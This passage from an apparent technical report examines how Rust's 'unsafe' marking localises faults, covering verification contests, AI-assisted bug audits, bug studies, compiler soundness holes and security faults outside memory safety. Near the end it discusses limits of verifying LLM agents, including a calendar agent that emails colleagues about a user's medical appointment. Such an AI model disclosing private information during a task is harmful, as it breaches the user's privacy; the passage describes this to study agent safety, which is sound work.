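Developers who write marked code mostly take it seriously. Those whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed and surveyed generally used it when they saw no alternative, and most said they would otherwise avoid it. Some had weaker reasons. One interviewee used it to speed a program up "a bit", and another found it simpler to allocate memory directly than to use the existing safe tools. The sample is probably more careful with marked code than Rust programmers as a whole, because McCormack and colleagues recruited mainly through Rust forums and interviewed only people who regularly worked with marked code.

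The developers rarely audit dependencies, which is a serious weakness because marked code is often there. In the 2018 sample, 38% of crates had marked code only in their dependencies, so a developer who checked only their own code in one of these crates would have found no marks to review. A search of the full dependency tree would have found them, but somebody has to run the search and then read unfamiliar code.

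A mark can also be hard to interpret. Rust's compiler warns about an unsafe block that contains no unsafe operation, but not about an unsafe function that contains none, because the programmer may have marked the function to impose a condition on callers. Evans and colleagues found that in 84% of the crates with at least one function marked `unsafe`, none of those functions performed an unsafe operation. Some of these marks must be justified, because ordinary arithmetic like that in `skip_ahead` can be dangerous. Others may be mistakes, and a reader can tell the difference only from the documentation.

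Rao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust*, try to make that documentation checkable with safety tags, short labels for the conditions a caller must meet. They reduced the requirements in the standard library's documentation to 21 tags. One tag, for instance, is for numbers that must stay within a given range, and it covers both an addition that must not overflow and a list that must not exceed the maximum size. The 21 tags cover 96.1% of the library's public unsafe functions, excluding some specific to particular processors.

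A tool then compares the tags on a function with the tags that its callers have acknowledged. In an example from Rao and colleagues, a library stores a memory address and later reads eight bytes from it, using an operation that works at any address. In the next version, the library's author switches to an operation that requires the address to be a multiple of eight. Every function's type stays the same, so programs that use the library still compile, but some of them now cause undefined behaviour. If the author adds a tag for the alignment requirement, the tool flags every caller that has not acknowledged it.

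Rao and colleagues applied the method to the standard library and found 61 missing or faulty tags across 27 functions. The Rust Project accepted all the corrections. The researchers have also formally proposed making tags a standard part of Rust. The tool checks only that somebody has acknowledged each condition, so it will accept incorrect code if the programmer has written the right tag above it.

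### The standard library contest

Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation have been trying to replace such acknowledgements with proofs. In November 2024 they opened a contest to show that Rust's standard library has no undefined behaviour. The organisers divide the work into challenges, each with a target, success criteria and a cash reward. A committee reviews the solutions.

Most of the proofs use Kani, the verification tool that *KaPilot* also targets. An ordinary test calls a function with particular values, such as 3 and 7, whereas a proof harness calls it with symbols that stand for every possible value, and Kani explores all the paths the function could take. If the function has a contract, Kani assumes the contract's condition on the inputs and checks its condition on the outputs. Kani normally follows a loop only up to a set number of rounds and reports a failure if that isn't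 enough, unless somebody supplies a rule that holds on every round.

In fifteen months contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, and the growth in new contracts levelled off around October 2025. The organisers then built Autoharness, which generates harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748, and 11,970 of them passed. Cook and colleagues break the results down by kind of function:

| Kind of function | Approximate number in the library | Harnesses written by hand | Automatic harnesses that passed | Of those, checked against a contract |
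|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked `unsafe` | 7,500 | 675 | 806 | 184 |
| Safe to call, with marked code inside | 3,000 | 12 | 970 | 44 |
| Other safe functions | 23,500 | 38 | 10,194 | 67 |

Contributors aimed 93% of their hand-written harnesses at functions marked `unsafe`, partly because the organisers had chosen the targets. They wrote only 12 for safe functions that contain marked code, although checked programs rely directly on those functions being sound. Contributors seem to have given more attention to marks on a function's signature than to marks inside its body.

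Automatic generation had the opposite bias, with about 85% of the passes for functions that had no marked code of their own. These proofs are still useful because Kani follows calls into any marked code underneath. The results are much weaker for functions marked `unsafe`. Of the 806 that passed, 622 had no contract, so Kani checked them on all inputs, including any that callers are supposed to rule out. Either those functions are harmless in the ways Kani can check, or their dangers are of a kind it cannot check, and someone has to inspect each one to find out which.

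With the hand-written proofs included, 989 functions, about 3% of the library, have passed against a contract. Autoharness had to skip more than 9,600 functions that work with many types of data, and nobody has solved the challenges on sharing data between threads. Kani does not detect data races or violations of the rules on overlapping references. It also does not check that functions preserve rules like "the length never exceeds the capacity", the rule `skip_ahead` broke.

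The contest found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. In the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026), one of the organisers took this as a sign that the library's existing tests work well. The proofs did expose errors in the marking, including functions that should have been marked `unsafe` but weren't, and SAFETY comments that were wrong. Reviewers had read and approved those comments, even though the library is one of the most widely used pieces of Rust code.

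The endorsement soon came into doubt. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory-safety bugs in the standard library, some of which a program with no marked code can trigger. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes how the lab found them with an AI-powered scanning system, and traces them to marked code that relied on something it shouldn't have, such as a user-supplied function or the operating system. The bugs are compatible with the contest's results, because little of the library had been proved against a contract and Kani does not check for many kinds of fault. But they show that "no bugs found" partly reflected where and how people had looked.

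### AI-assisted audits

Bae's was one of several AI-assisted searches of Rust code in 2026. Davidoff, who leads a volunteer group on Rust security, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to look for memory-safety bugs in widely used crates. For each suspected bug, the model had to write a small test that made Miri, the interpreter that detects undefined behaviour, report an error. Davidoff saw only the suspected bugs that produced such an error. The setup was otherwise just a coding agent and a prompt, and it led to dozens of confirmed issues.

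None of the bugs was devastating. The most serious was in jxl-grid, part of a decoder for JPEG XL images. On 32-bit machines, a very large image could cause an overflow when the decoder calculated a buffer's length, making it write outside the buffer. According to RustSec's advisory, *Out-of-bounds writes due to integer overflow in jxl-grid* (2026), an attacker might use this to run their own code. Davidoff had previously tested the crate with many random inputs but missed the bug because it occurs only with unusually large images on 32-bit machines.

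Miri makes this kind of audit practical because a maintainer who receives a failing test does not have to judge the model's reasoning. The method works only on code that Miri can run. Miri cannot run calls to C, so Davidoff used less precise tools for those. The method also depends on Rust having rules that a program can check, and nobody has such rules for a neural network.

In a larger project, *rust-in-peace*, Sergei G (2026) reported 63 findings that an agent-assisted process had confirmed by triggering the fault in a running program, and 33 fixes by early August. The targets included Rust components of the Chromium browser and OpenAI's Codex. Many of the findings were crashes, slowdowns or ordinary logic errors with no connection to marked code, so fewer than 63 were failures in unsafe blocks. Several of the bugs were two or three layers down in a program's dependencies, where a fix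 doesn't reach the program until every crate in between has published an update.

Marks do affect where these searches begin. When the Rust Foundation's AI security engineer started work in June 2026, the first task was to decide which crates to scan. The Rust Foundation's *My First Month as AI Security Engineer in Residence* lists whether a crate uses `unsafe` as one signal, alongside its recent downloads, whether it runs code during compilation and whether Rust itself depends on it. Scans of the top 200 or so crates have found many valid bugs. It is sensible to use marks as only one signal, because some serious problems have no mark nearby. Zoghbi and colleagues (2026) note that a crate with no unsafe code can still delete files or contact a server. And according to Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026), Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its model Claude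 had found dozens of holes in Rust's own checking, including one that lets a five-line program with no marked code read released memory.

### Who may write the safety argument

The Rust Project's policy allows contributors to use a language model to find bugs, as long as they personally verify each one. It also allows models to review code, but a model's approval can never replace a human's. The policy bans model-written SAFETY comments and most model-written code that affects soundness.

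This is partly because such mistakes are hard to see. The Rust Project warns that language models excel at "generating plausible-looking code" and that testing for soundness is difficult. As a rule of thumb for the compiler, its *Reviewing with LLMs* advises reviewers to keep model-written code out of places "where wrong code does not look wrong".

It makes sense to treat bug reports and safety comments differently. A failing test is conclusive no matter who or what wrote it. A SAFETY comment is useful to a reviewer largely because somebody had to think the problem through to write it, and a model can produce a convincing comment without anyone having done so. The contest's organisers have tried using a model to translate SAFETY comments into contracts that Kani can check, but a person still has to review each contract before they accept it.

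The policy relies heavily on contributors' honesty. By its own account, many of its clauses are unenforceable, and the aim is at least to make contributors choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them. It covers only Rust's main repository, which leaves out most crates, so a developer who finds a SAFETY comment in a dependency may have no way to know whether a person ever worked through the argument.

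## How do faults in marked code reach code that was checked?

If the reasoning in a SAFETY comment is wrong, the fault may surface in an unmarked function written by a programmer who has never seen the comment. This happens when a safe interface guarantees more than the marked code inside it provides, or when marked code relies on unmarked code that contains a mistake. Occasionally the compiler accepts a program it should reject, and that program can corrupt memory without containing any marked code.

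### Interfaces that promise too much

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe4U*, give the example of a list with a function called `get_unchecked`. It carries the `unsafe` mark, and its documentation requires an index that is at least zero and smaller than the list's length. This safe function calls it after testing only the lower bound:

```rust
pub fn get_partially_checked(&self, t: isize) -> Option<&T> {
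    if t >= 0 {
        Some(unsafe { self.arr.get_unchecked(t) })
    } else {
        None
    }
}
```

Suppose the list has three items, in positions 0 to 2. The function correctly returns "none" for index −1 and the last item for index 2. But index 7 also passes the test, so the marked code reads memory past the end of the list and returns it as if it were an item. The caller contains no unsafe code, and the compiler accepts the call because the signature allows any whole number.

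From then on, the bad value looks like any other. The function's return type is a reference to a valid item, so the caller may store the value or pass it to other functions. If the items are strings, each one contains the address of its text, and a function that prints the bad value will use whatever number is there as that address. The program may then crash in the printing function, even though that function is correct.

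Bae, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *RUDRA*, define a faulty function in a way that covers this. In simplified notation, a function $F$ has a memory-safety bug if and only if

$$\exists v \in \text{Safe}(\text{arg}_F):\ F(v) \text{ violates memory safety} \ \lor\ F(v) \notin \text{Safe}(\text{ret}_F).$$

$\text{Safe}(T)$ is the set of values of type $T$ that checked code can create, and $\text{arg}_F$ and $\text{ret}_F$ are the function's input and output types. A function that returns an invalid value is therefore faulty even if that value has not yet caused an error.

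A reviewer can't find these functions just by looking for a missing `if`, because code can meet an unsafe function's conditions without one. Li and colleagues found 34 patterns for meeting such conditions in the standard library and the 500 most downloaded crates. For instance, a program can keep an index smaller than the length by testing it, or by calculating it as the remainder after dividing another number by the length. Language models tended to accept only an explicit test. Li and colleagues' tool, Safe4U, therefore splits a function's documentation into separate conditions and asks a model about each one, with examples of acceptable ways to meet it. The tool found 9 of 11 unsound functions from a public vulnerability database. It also found 22 more among 2,849 safe functions in popular crates, and developers have confirmed and fixed 16 of those.

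Qin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Memory and Thread Safety Practices and Issues in Real-World Rust Programs*, sampled 250 functions from Rust's standard library that contain marked code but are safe to call. Of these, 58% made no explicit test and relied instead on receiving suitable inputs or running in suitable circumstances. Among the 250 functions and 400 similar ones from applications, 19 had inadequate protection, though none of the 19 had caused a bug in the programs studied.

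One of those cases was a queue with a function `peek`, which returns a reference to the first item, and a function `pop`, which removes that item. Both took only a shared reference to the queue. The borrow checker therefore allowed a program to call `peek`, then `pop`, and then use the reference from `peek`, even though the item might no longer exist. The mistake is in the signature of `pop`, which should require exclusive access because `pop` changes the queue. The compiler would then reject that sequence of calls.

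Callers can supply functions as well as values, and functions are harder to guard against. The standard library's `retain` function uses a function from the caller to decide which characters of a string to keep. Bae and colleagues found that `retain` could leave the string corrupted if the caller's function panicked. A Rust program panics when it meets an error it cannot recover from. It abandons what it was doing and releases the values involved, though code further out can catch the panic and carry on.

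Their example is the string "0è0", which takes up four bytes because "è" needs two. In hexadecimal, the bytes are `30 C3 A8 30`.

1. The caller's function rejects the first "0", which leaves one byte to fill.
2. It accepts "è", so `retain` moves that character's two bytes one place to the left. The memory now contains `C3 A8 A8 30`.
3. It panics on the last "0", before `retain` has corrected the string's length.

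The string still has four bytes, but the second `A8` is half a character, which Rust does not allow in a string. Other code in the standard library assumes that every string is valid, and can break memory safety if it receives this one. The fix sets the string's length to zero before the loop and restores it at the end. If the caller's function panics now, the text is lost, but the string is left empty and valid.

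A bug in `join`, which combines several pieces of text with a separator, arose because the function relied on the caller's code to be consistent. It read each piece's text twice, first to calculate how much memory to reserve and then to copy the text, but a type can legally return different text each time. If each of three pieces returned "123456" the first time and "0" the second, with a hyphen as the separator, `join` would reserve 20 bytes, fill 5 and return a 20-byte string whose last 15 bytes were whatever was already in memory. According to Bae and colleagues, reviewers missed the bug because the second read was inside a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands into code. The repaired `join` sets the string's length to the number of bytes it has written.

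### Mistakes in checked code

The inconsistent text given to `join` was strange but legal, so the fault was in `join`. In other cases the checked code is plainly wrong. This simplified version of an example from Qin and colleagues passes data to a C function that signs it:

```rust
pub fn sign(data: Option<&[u8]>) {
    let p = match data {
        Some(d) => Buffer::new(d).as_ptr(), // the Buffer ends here
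        None => ptr::null_mut(),
    };
    unsafe { c_sign(p) }; // `c_sign` still follows `p`
}
```

`Buffer` holds the data in a form the C function can read, and `as_ptr` returns its address. The program does not store the `Buffer` in a variable, so Rust frees it before the `match` expression finishes. `p` then points to freed memory, which `c_sign` reads. The borrow checker would have caught this with an ordinary reference, but it does not track raw pointers. Rust requires a mark for following a raw pointer but not for creating one, so the mistake is in unmarked lines. Keeping the `Buffer` in a variable until `c_sign` finishes fixes the bug without changing the unsafe block.

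Mistakes in checked code often cause memory errors in marked code. In 11 of the 14 use-after-free bugs that Qin and colleagues examined, checked code released an object too early and marked code then followed a pointer to it. In 17 of the 21 buffer overflows, checked code miscalculated a size or an index that marked code then used. Some of the functions tested their inputs, but the tests were ineffective because of faulty logic, inconsistent data or an arithmetic overflow.

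Private fields like those of the growable array limit how much checked code the marked code relies on, but they don't make that code correct.

The trusted code can also change later. Rust normally works out whether threads can safely share a type. When it cannot, a programmer may promise that they can, in a marked line separate from the type's functions. The promise covers all of the type's functions, including any added later. Bae and colleagues warn that a developer who doesn't know about the promise may add an ordinary function that is not safe to use from several threads. Checked code can then cause a data race. The change that made this possible contains no unsafe code, so a team that gives extra scrutiny only to changes containing the word `unsafe` would miss it.

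Such a promise can also be wrong from the beginning. Rust's official `futures` library had a guard object that gave a program access to part of the data behind a lock. The library's promise was that threads could safely share the guard if they could safely share the whole data. It did not require this of the part, which could have a different type. Checked code could therefore make two threads update the same counter without coordination. The promise and the function that created the guard were in different places in the source file, which made the missing requirement hard to notice in review.

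### Holes in the compiler

All these faults involve marked code, but a hole in the type system needs none, because the compiler's own rules allow a harmful program. One of the oldest known holes, on Rust's public list of issues since May 2015, concerns lifetimes, the periods during which references are valid. Lifetime names start with an apostrophe, and `'static` means the whole run of the program.

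```rust
fn shorten<'a, 'b, T>(_: &'a &'b (), v: &'b T) -> &'a T { v }

fn make_permanent<'a, T>(x: &'a T) -> &'static T {
    let f: fn(_, &'a T) -> &'static T = shorten;
    f(&&(), x)
}
```

The program turns a temporary reference into a permanent one:

1. `shorten` takes a reference that is valid for `'b` and returns it as valid for `'a`. This is harmless if `'b` lasts at least as long as `'a`.
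2. The compiler infers this condition from the first argument, which `shorten` otherwise ignores. The argument is a reference, valid for `'a`, to another reference that is valid for `'b`. Such a thing makes sense only if the inner reference lasts at least as long as the outer one.
3. `make_permanent` stores `shorten` in the variable `f`, whose type makes the returned reference permanent while `x` remains temporary. The condition is now false, but the compiler did not check it again at this point.
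4. `f` still needs a first argument. Rust lets a longer-lived reference stand in for a shorter-lived one, so a permanent reference to a permanent reference will do.
5. `f` returns `x` as a permanent reference. The program can release the data behind `x` and go on reading it.

The compiler now rejects this version, and one of the Rust Project's tests checks for an error saying that the lifetime may not be long enough. But that repair did not cover function types that must work for every possible lifetime, so more elaborate versions of the trick remained possible. RustBelt's proof doesn't rule out such holes because it covers λRust's typing rules, not the real compiler's checks.

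The hole is hard to close completely without rejecting correct programs. The compiler could stop making the inference in step 2, but many correct functions depend on it. The Rust forum thread *Generic function failing to satisfy "any" lifetime on argument* discusses a more careful repair, in which a function's type includes the inferred condition. The type of `f` would then include the requirement that `'b` outlast `'a`, and the compiler could check it in step 3.

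In 2026 the Rust Project adopted the goal of fixing every known hole of this kind, so that `unsafe` would be the only way to cause undefined behaviour. Its plan, *Project Zero*, rules out fixing only the important ones. The Rust Project accepts that some programs relying on unsound behaviour will stop compiling, but it wants to warn programmers first. According to the plan, simple fixes for the remaining holes would break valid safe code, so the compiler needs new abilities before anyone can close them.

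Much of the work depends on replacing the trait solver, the part of the compiler that determines whether a type provides the functions that other code needs from it. The new solver took over one of the old one's jobs in Rust 1.84, and the developers planned to move the rest over in 2026. They also planned to try letting types carry conditions, as the repair above requires. But the check that would use those conditions to close most holes like the one in `make_permanent` is listed under "Future", not 2026. So some known holes will remain at the end of 2026 even if the plan stays on schedule.

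According to the Rust Project, these bugs have rarely, if ever, affected software in real use. That is plausible, since few people would write `make_permanent` by accident. But this record is less reassuring for an application that runs code from strangers or an AI agent, because an attacker may need only one obscure bug.

### What the bug studies found

Qin and colleagues measured how often faults cross between checked and marked code. They took 70 memory-safety bugs from five large Rust programs (a browser engine, two operating systems, a database and a blockchain client), five popular libraries and two vulnerability databases. At least two people examined each bug. The researchers treated the place where developers applied the fix as the cause and the place where the symptom appeared as the effect.

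| | Effect in checked code | Effect in marked code |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause in checked code** | 1 | 31 |
| **Cause in marked code** | 15 | 23 |

In 46 of the 70 bugs, the cause was in marked code and the effect in checked code, or the reverse. The only bug confined to checked code came from Rust 0.3, a very early version, and the compiler now rejects the code that caused it.

The split between the rows depends on where the developers chose to repair each fault. Often they could have either corrected a bad index in checked code or made the marked code reject it. The table is therefore better evidence that faults cross the boundary than that one side is to blame.

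Of the 15 bugs with causes in marked code and effects in checked code, seven involved checked code reading memory that marked code had not filled properly. In another four, marked code copied a value without taking it from its original owner, so the value had two owners. Each owner then released the same memory automatically, so there was no faulty line to find where the error occurred.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined a larger sample of 186 bug reports by hand. The sample included every memory-safety bug in Rust software that had a CVE number, an identifier from the main public vulnerability database, by the end of 2020. They found that every bug required unsafe code, except one in the compiler. Many of the reports concerned unsound interfaces that a caller could misuse, not programs that had gone wrong.

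Bae and colleagues searched for new bugs with a program called Rudra, which looks for three patterns, including those behind the `retain` bug and the bug in the `futures` library. To find faults like the one in `retain`, it looks for marked code that bypasses Rust's ownership rules, for example by reserving memory without yet filling it, and then runs a function that the caller supplied. Rudra scanned 43,000 packages in six and a half hours and helped find 264 new memory-safety bugs. Two were in the standard library and one was in the compiler's own code, so experienced programmers had made these mistakes too.

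These bugs cannot be used to estimate what proportion of memory faults come from marked code, because Rudra only looks for faults that involve it. They also made up 51.6% of the memory-safety bugs reported to RustSec, Rust's advisory database, from 2016 to September 2021, so any later study that draws on RustSec partly reflects which kinds of bugs Rudra can detect.

Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Security Risks in the Rust Ecosystem*, seem at first to contradict the other studies. They collected 433 vulnerabilities of all kinds, disclosed between November 2014 and May 2022, and found fixes for 180. They treated the lines each fix removed as the vulnerable code and checked whether the functions containing those lines were declared safe or unsafe. Of the 715 functions affected, 684 (just over 95%) were declared safe, and only 41.5% of those contained an unsafe block.

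### Why safe functions appear so often

The studies can all be right because they classify the same bug by different features. Suppose a developer repairs `get_partially_checked` by replacing the line `if t >= 0 {` with one that tests both bounds. Xu and colleagues would say that the bug requires unsafe code, because there would be no invalid read without the unsafe block. Zheng and colleagues would count a safe function, because its signature isn't marked `unsafe`, but not an unsafe block, because the replaced line is outside it. Qin and colleagues would place the cause in checked code and the effect in marked code.

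Programmers deliberately wrap marked code in functions offered as safe, so its faults show up inside those functions. Of the 54 bugs in Qin and colleagues' sample that took effect in marked code, 26 did so inside such a function.

The baseline for the 95% figure is 97.4%, the share of functions in the vulnerable packages that were declared safe, out of about 140,600 that Zheng and colleagues counted. Functions marked `unsafe` made up 2.6% of all functions but 4.3% of those affected, about 1.7 times the share expected by chance. The vulnerable code also contained relatively more unsafe blocks than the packages as a whole. Both differences were statistically significant when the researchers compared packages.

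Those differences would probably be larger if the sample contained only memory faults. About 40% of the vulnerabilities that Zheng and colleagues could categorise had nothing to do with memory. Some involved a program opening the wrong file or using up the machine's resources, and the fixes for these removed no marked code. Similarly, in *Fearless Unsafe*, Cui, Mao and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 419 Rust entries in the CVE database up to January 2024 and traced 198 to misuse of unsafe code, so marks do not help to find the causes of the other 221.

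Reviewers who read only the unsafe blocks would miss a lot, even among memory faults. At least half of the fixes for invalid memory access that Zheng and colleagues analysed removed no line inside an unsafe block. Some of those fixes may have added a test, which the method records poorly because it looks at removed lines. But the result agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that developers made 32 of 70 repairs in checked code.

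### Finding the cause and limiting the damage

When a C program corrupts memory, the mistake could be almost anywhere in it. In a Rust program, the search can start with the marked code and extend to whatever that code relies on, usually the surrounding module. If the mistake isn't there, it could be in the compiler, though that is unlikely. Qin and colleagues suggest that bug-finding tools skip checked code unconnected to marked code. Rudra takes a similar approach, which helps explain how it could scan nearly two packages a second. The search can sometimes be narrowed further by looking at calls to standard library functions, which come with written conditions. These functions were involved in 86% of the cases that Cui and colleagues traced to misused unsafe code.

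Marking narrows the search for a fault but doesn't guarantee a quick discovery, because somebody still has to suspect a problem and read the code. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, vulnerabilities were disclosed an average of 770 days after they were introduced.

Marked and checked code share the same memory when the program runs, so an unsafe block that writes to the wrong address can change a variable that belongs to a correct function in another library. The mark only determines which operations the compiler allows, so it doesn't limit this damage. In Android's near miss, the guard pages that would have stopped the overflow came from the memory allocator, which adds them regardless of which code is marked.

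A marked language model would have the same limitation. If an agent sends a customer the wrong contract, the mark gives investigators reason to suspect the model and the code that prepared its input and acted on its output. But a summary the model writes is ordinary text, and any function that accepts text can act on it.

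## Which properties does the marking protect?

Rust's `unsafe` keyword protects only the absence of undefined behaviour, so a program can still leak medical records or delete the wrong files even if all its marked code is correct. Tiffany and colleagues call the absence of undefined behaviour Rust's "central (and only) promise". They found that several research systems rely on other properties of Rust code, which marked code may break even when it is correct.

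### Incidental properties

Tiffany and colleagues call a property incidental if it holds in all fully checked code but breaking it does not cause undefined behaviour. They give three examples:

- code outside a module cannot access the module's private fields;
- data that a program can reach through a read-only reference does not change while the reference lasts;
- the lifetimes in a program's types show which references might lead to the same data.

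These are easy to mistake for part of Rust's guarantee because they always hold in checked code. A `Mutex` breaks the second one by design but causes no data race, because only one thread at a time can change the data.

An incidental property is guaranteed only if the program and its libraries contain no marked code. Few real programs meet this condition, so many systems accept "locally safe" code, which has no unsafe blocks of its own but may call libraries that do. Tiffany and colleagues confirmed that locally safe code can defeat seven such systems, including Sesame, which some of these researchers had built.

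Sesame enforces privacy rules in web applications. It keeps each piece of sensitive data in a container with private fields for the data and for the policy on its use. Application code can reach the data only through Sesame's functions, which check the policy first. In the example application, a homework submission site, each student's answer has a policy that forbids logging it.

A program has to convert a value to text before logging it, but library authors often forget to provide a conversion for their types. Tiffany and colleagues wrote a helper library that converts any type. It uses marked code to reinterpret a value's memory, so it can read all the fields, including private ones. If an application developer adds one line asking for this conversion, an ordinary print statement will write the student's answer to the log. The application contains no unsafe block, and Miri found no undefined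 behaviour.

The researchers built the helper library themselves, so the example shows that such a leak is possible but not how often it happens. They also reproduced the leak with a second library. Sesame's partial defence is to store a scrambled version of the data's address. This makes operations take roughly twice as long in small benchmarks, and it does not stop marked code from swapping the policy for a more permissive one.

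The second case study is RedLeaf, an experimental operating system designed to survive the crash of one of its parts. A part can share data by transferring ownership of it or by lending a read-only reference. After a crash, RedLeaf cleans up only what the crashed part owned, on the assumption that the part could not have changed anything it borrowed. But a standard Rust type called `RefCell` allows changes through a read-only reference. Tiffany and colleagues wrote a scheduler, the part that chooses which thread runs next, and shared the list of waiting threads with it in a `RefCell`. If the scheduler takes a thread off the list and then crashes, RedLeaf does not put the thread back, and the thread never runs again.

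RedLeaf's designers could ban such types from shared memory. Developers would then lose common data structures, such as doubly linked lists, even in parts that never make a forbidden change.

The full list of affected systems includes one by Boucher and colleagues for serverless functions, which are small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand:

| System | Purpose | Property it relies on | What can go wrong |
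|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame | Enforcing privacy policies | Private fields | Data leaks, broken policies |
| RedLeaf | Isolating parts of an operating system | Read-only references | No recovery after some crashes |
| Flowistry | Analysing how data flows through a program | Lifetimes and read-only references | Missed flows |
| NetBricks | Isolating network functions from each other | Read-only references | Changes to a packet after a function has sent it |
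| Cocoon | Controlling where secret data can go | Private fields and read-only references | Data leaks |
| Boucher and colleagues' system | Isolating serverless functions | Isolation by the language | Data leaks between functions |
| Rex | Safe extensions to an operating system's core | Lifetimes and release of resources | Corruption and crashes |

### Finding the marked code that matters

Tiffany and colleagues propose that a system's designers name the property they rely on and use a tool to find marked code that could break it. Only some operations can break a given property. For example, reinterpreting memory can expose a private field, but the operation underlying `RefCell` can't. Their prototype, Sniffer, finds the functions an application can reach, including those in libraries, and searches them for the relevant operations. For Sesame, it reports only operations that involve a policy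 container.

A plain search for unsafe code in the homework application and its libraries finds 33,735 regions. Only 9,982 are reachable from the page that accepts homework, and Sniffer flags 12. One is the real leak. Of the 11 false alarms, five are harmless pointer arithmetic, and six arise because Sniffer cannot always determine which function a call will reach and so includes every candidate.

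A developer could check twelve warnings in an afternoon, but the evidence is preliminary. Sniffer found two faults that its developers already knew about, and they could test it only on extracts from their RedLeaf example because the tool does not support RedLeaf's version of the compiler. Somebody also has to judge each warning. Developers who want to follow the rules can do this, but a system that loads code from strangers cannot rely on those strangers to judge the warnings. Code from an AI agent poses the same problem if the designers treat the model as a possible attacker, as Odersky and colleagues do.

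### Security faults without memory errors

The leak in Sesame involved marked code, but many security faults have nothing to do with memory, and an audit of Rust coreutils found many examples. Coreutils are the basic commands of a Unix-like system, such as `cp` for copying files and `rm` for deleting them. The uutils project rewrote the GNU versions in Rust, and Ubuntu made the rewrite its default in version 25.10.

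Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, then hired the security firm Zellic to examine rust-coreutils. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, Zellic found 113 issues, 73 in a first round on the most sensitive tools and 40 in a second round on the rest. Coopersmith (2026), in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, quotes the auditors' ratings for the first round: 7 critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low. In total, 44 issues received CVE numbers, which Canonical disclosed in April 2026.

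Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, reprints all 44 official descriptions, and none describes a memory-safety fault. Ten of them mention the same kind of race, in which a program checks or changes a file and then looks it up again by name. Here is a simplified version of one, from the `install` command:

```rust
fs::remove_file(dest)?;           // delete the old file
let mut f = File::create(dest)?;  // look up the name again
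io::copy(&mut source, &mut f)?;   // write the new contents
```

If an administrator runs this in a folder where another user can also create files, that user can create a link called `dest` to the system's password file after the first line runs and before the second does. `File::create` follows the link, and the program overwrites the password file. Opening the file with an option that fails if anything already has that name fixes the bug. The faulty version compiles because the type of `dest` records only that it is a file name, not which file the name will lead to a moment later.

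The worst fault was in `chroot`, which runs a command with access to only one folder. It entered the folder and then looked up the user's name while it still had full privileges. The lookup could load program libraries from the folder, so an attacker who could write there could run code with full privileges. Looking up the name before entering the folder fixed the fault.

Some of the CVEs are faults only because people expected something else. GNU's `kill -1` reads `-1` as a signal number and requires a process to send it to. The Rust version read the same command as an instruction to stop every process the user could see. A new tool could define the command either way, but existing scripts depend on GNU's definition.

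corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* points out that the audit found no buffer overflows, uses of released memory or data races, while GNU's C version has had memory faults in recent years. The Rust code may still contain some that the auditors missed. But on this evidence Rust did what its designers intended, and the remaining faults were outside its guarantee. corrode even suggests that the file races are in some ways easier to avoid in C, because C programmers tend to keep a file open and refer to it directly, whereas Rust's most convenient functions look it up by name each time.

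Ubuntu 26.04 kept GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because of these races. Funk, who works on the GNU version and admits to perhaps overestimating the danger, could still reproduce three of the reported faults on a fully updated Ubuntu 26.04. According to heise online's *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0*, a later release included security improvements prompted by the audit and had less unsafe code. These are separate improvements, because a version of `install` with no unsafe code could still overwrite the password file.

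### What could a mark on a learned module protect?

A designer who marks a language model as unverified has to choose which property the marking should protect, and evidence that it protects one property may not be evidence that it protects another.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. With the user's agreement, the agent moves the meeting. It then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. No attacker is involved, and the agent uses only tools it is supposed to use.

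A designer could try to protect any of four properties with a rule for this agent:

| Property | Possible rule | What the rule still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs within a numerical range | No meeting moves by more than three days | Moving a meeting to 3 a.m. |
| No unauthorised effect | The agent may only change events and email the people invited | Telling a colleague about the medical appointment |
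| No leak of secrets | Details of an event go only to people invited to it | Cancelling an important meeting |
| No harm | Nobody can write one that covers every case | Depends on who defines harm |

A range is the easiest property to state exactly. A program can test each output with one comparison, as `score_or_none` tests an index, and the test works however the model produced the number. But passing the test does not show that the number is right. A distance sensor with a neural network inside may report 40 metres, well within its range, when a pedestrian is 10 metres away. Contracts for perception networks are meant to relate the output to the scene, and that relation is much harder to specify than a range.

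"No unauthorised effect" is also precise once somebody has listed the effects and who may cause them. The protection depends heavily on how detailed the list is. If "send email" is a single permission, the agent either cannot notify anybody or can tell colleagues anything it knows. A finer list might allow only a fixed message with the meeting's new time. That would have prevented the leak but removed much of the reason for using a language model.

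Secrecy has an exact definition, noninterference, which requires that changing the secrets never changes what outsiders see. This is too strict for the calendar agent. The meeting moved because of the appointment, so colleagues can infer from the new time alone that the user was probably busy at noon. Most useful systems need exceptions of this kind. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes systems that pass secret data through a "sanitizer" before releasing it. The system's structure can ensure that no data bypasses the sanitizer, but someone still has to show that the sanitizer removes the right things.

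"No harm" is the property people most want and the hardest to state. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) note that Alice may consider a program safe if it damages Bob but not her, and that both may approve a program because neither notices that it damages Eve. They therefore leave danger undefined and assume they are given one program known to be dangerous. They prove that even then, no algorithm can predict for every agent whether it will run that program or an equivalent one.

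Their proof uses an agent that runs some harmless program $p$ on an input $x$ and, if $p$ ever finishes, runs a dangerous program. So

$$\text{the agent is unsafe on } x \iff p \text{ finishes on } x.$$

An algorithm that could always predict the agent's behaviour could also tell whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, prediction is possible in principle but intractable in the worst case.

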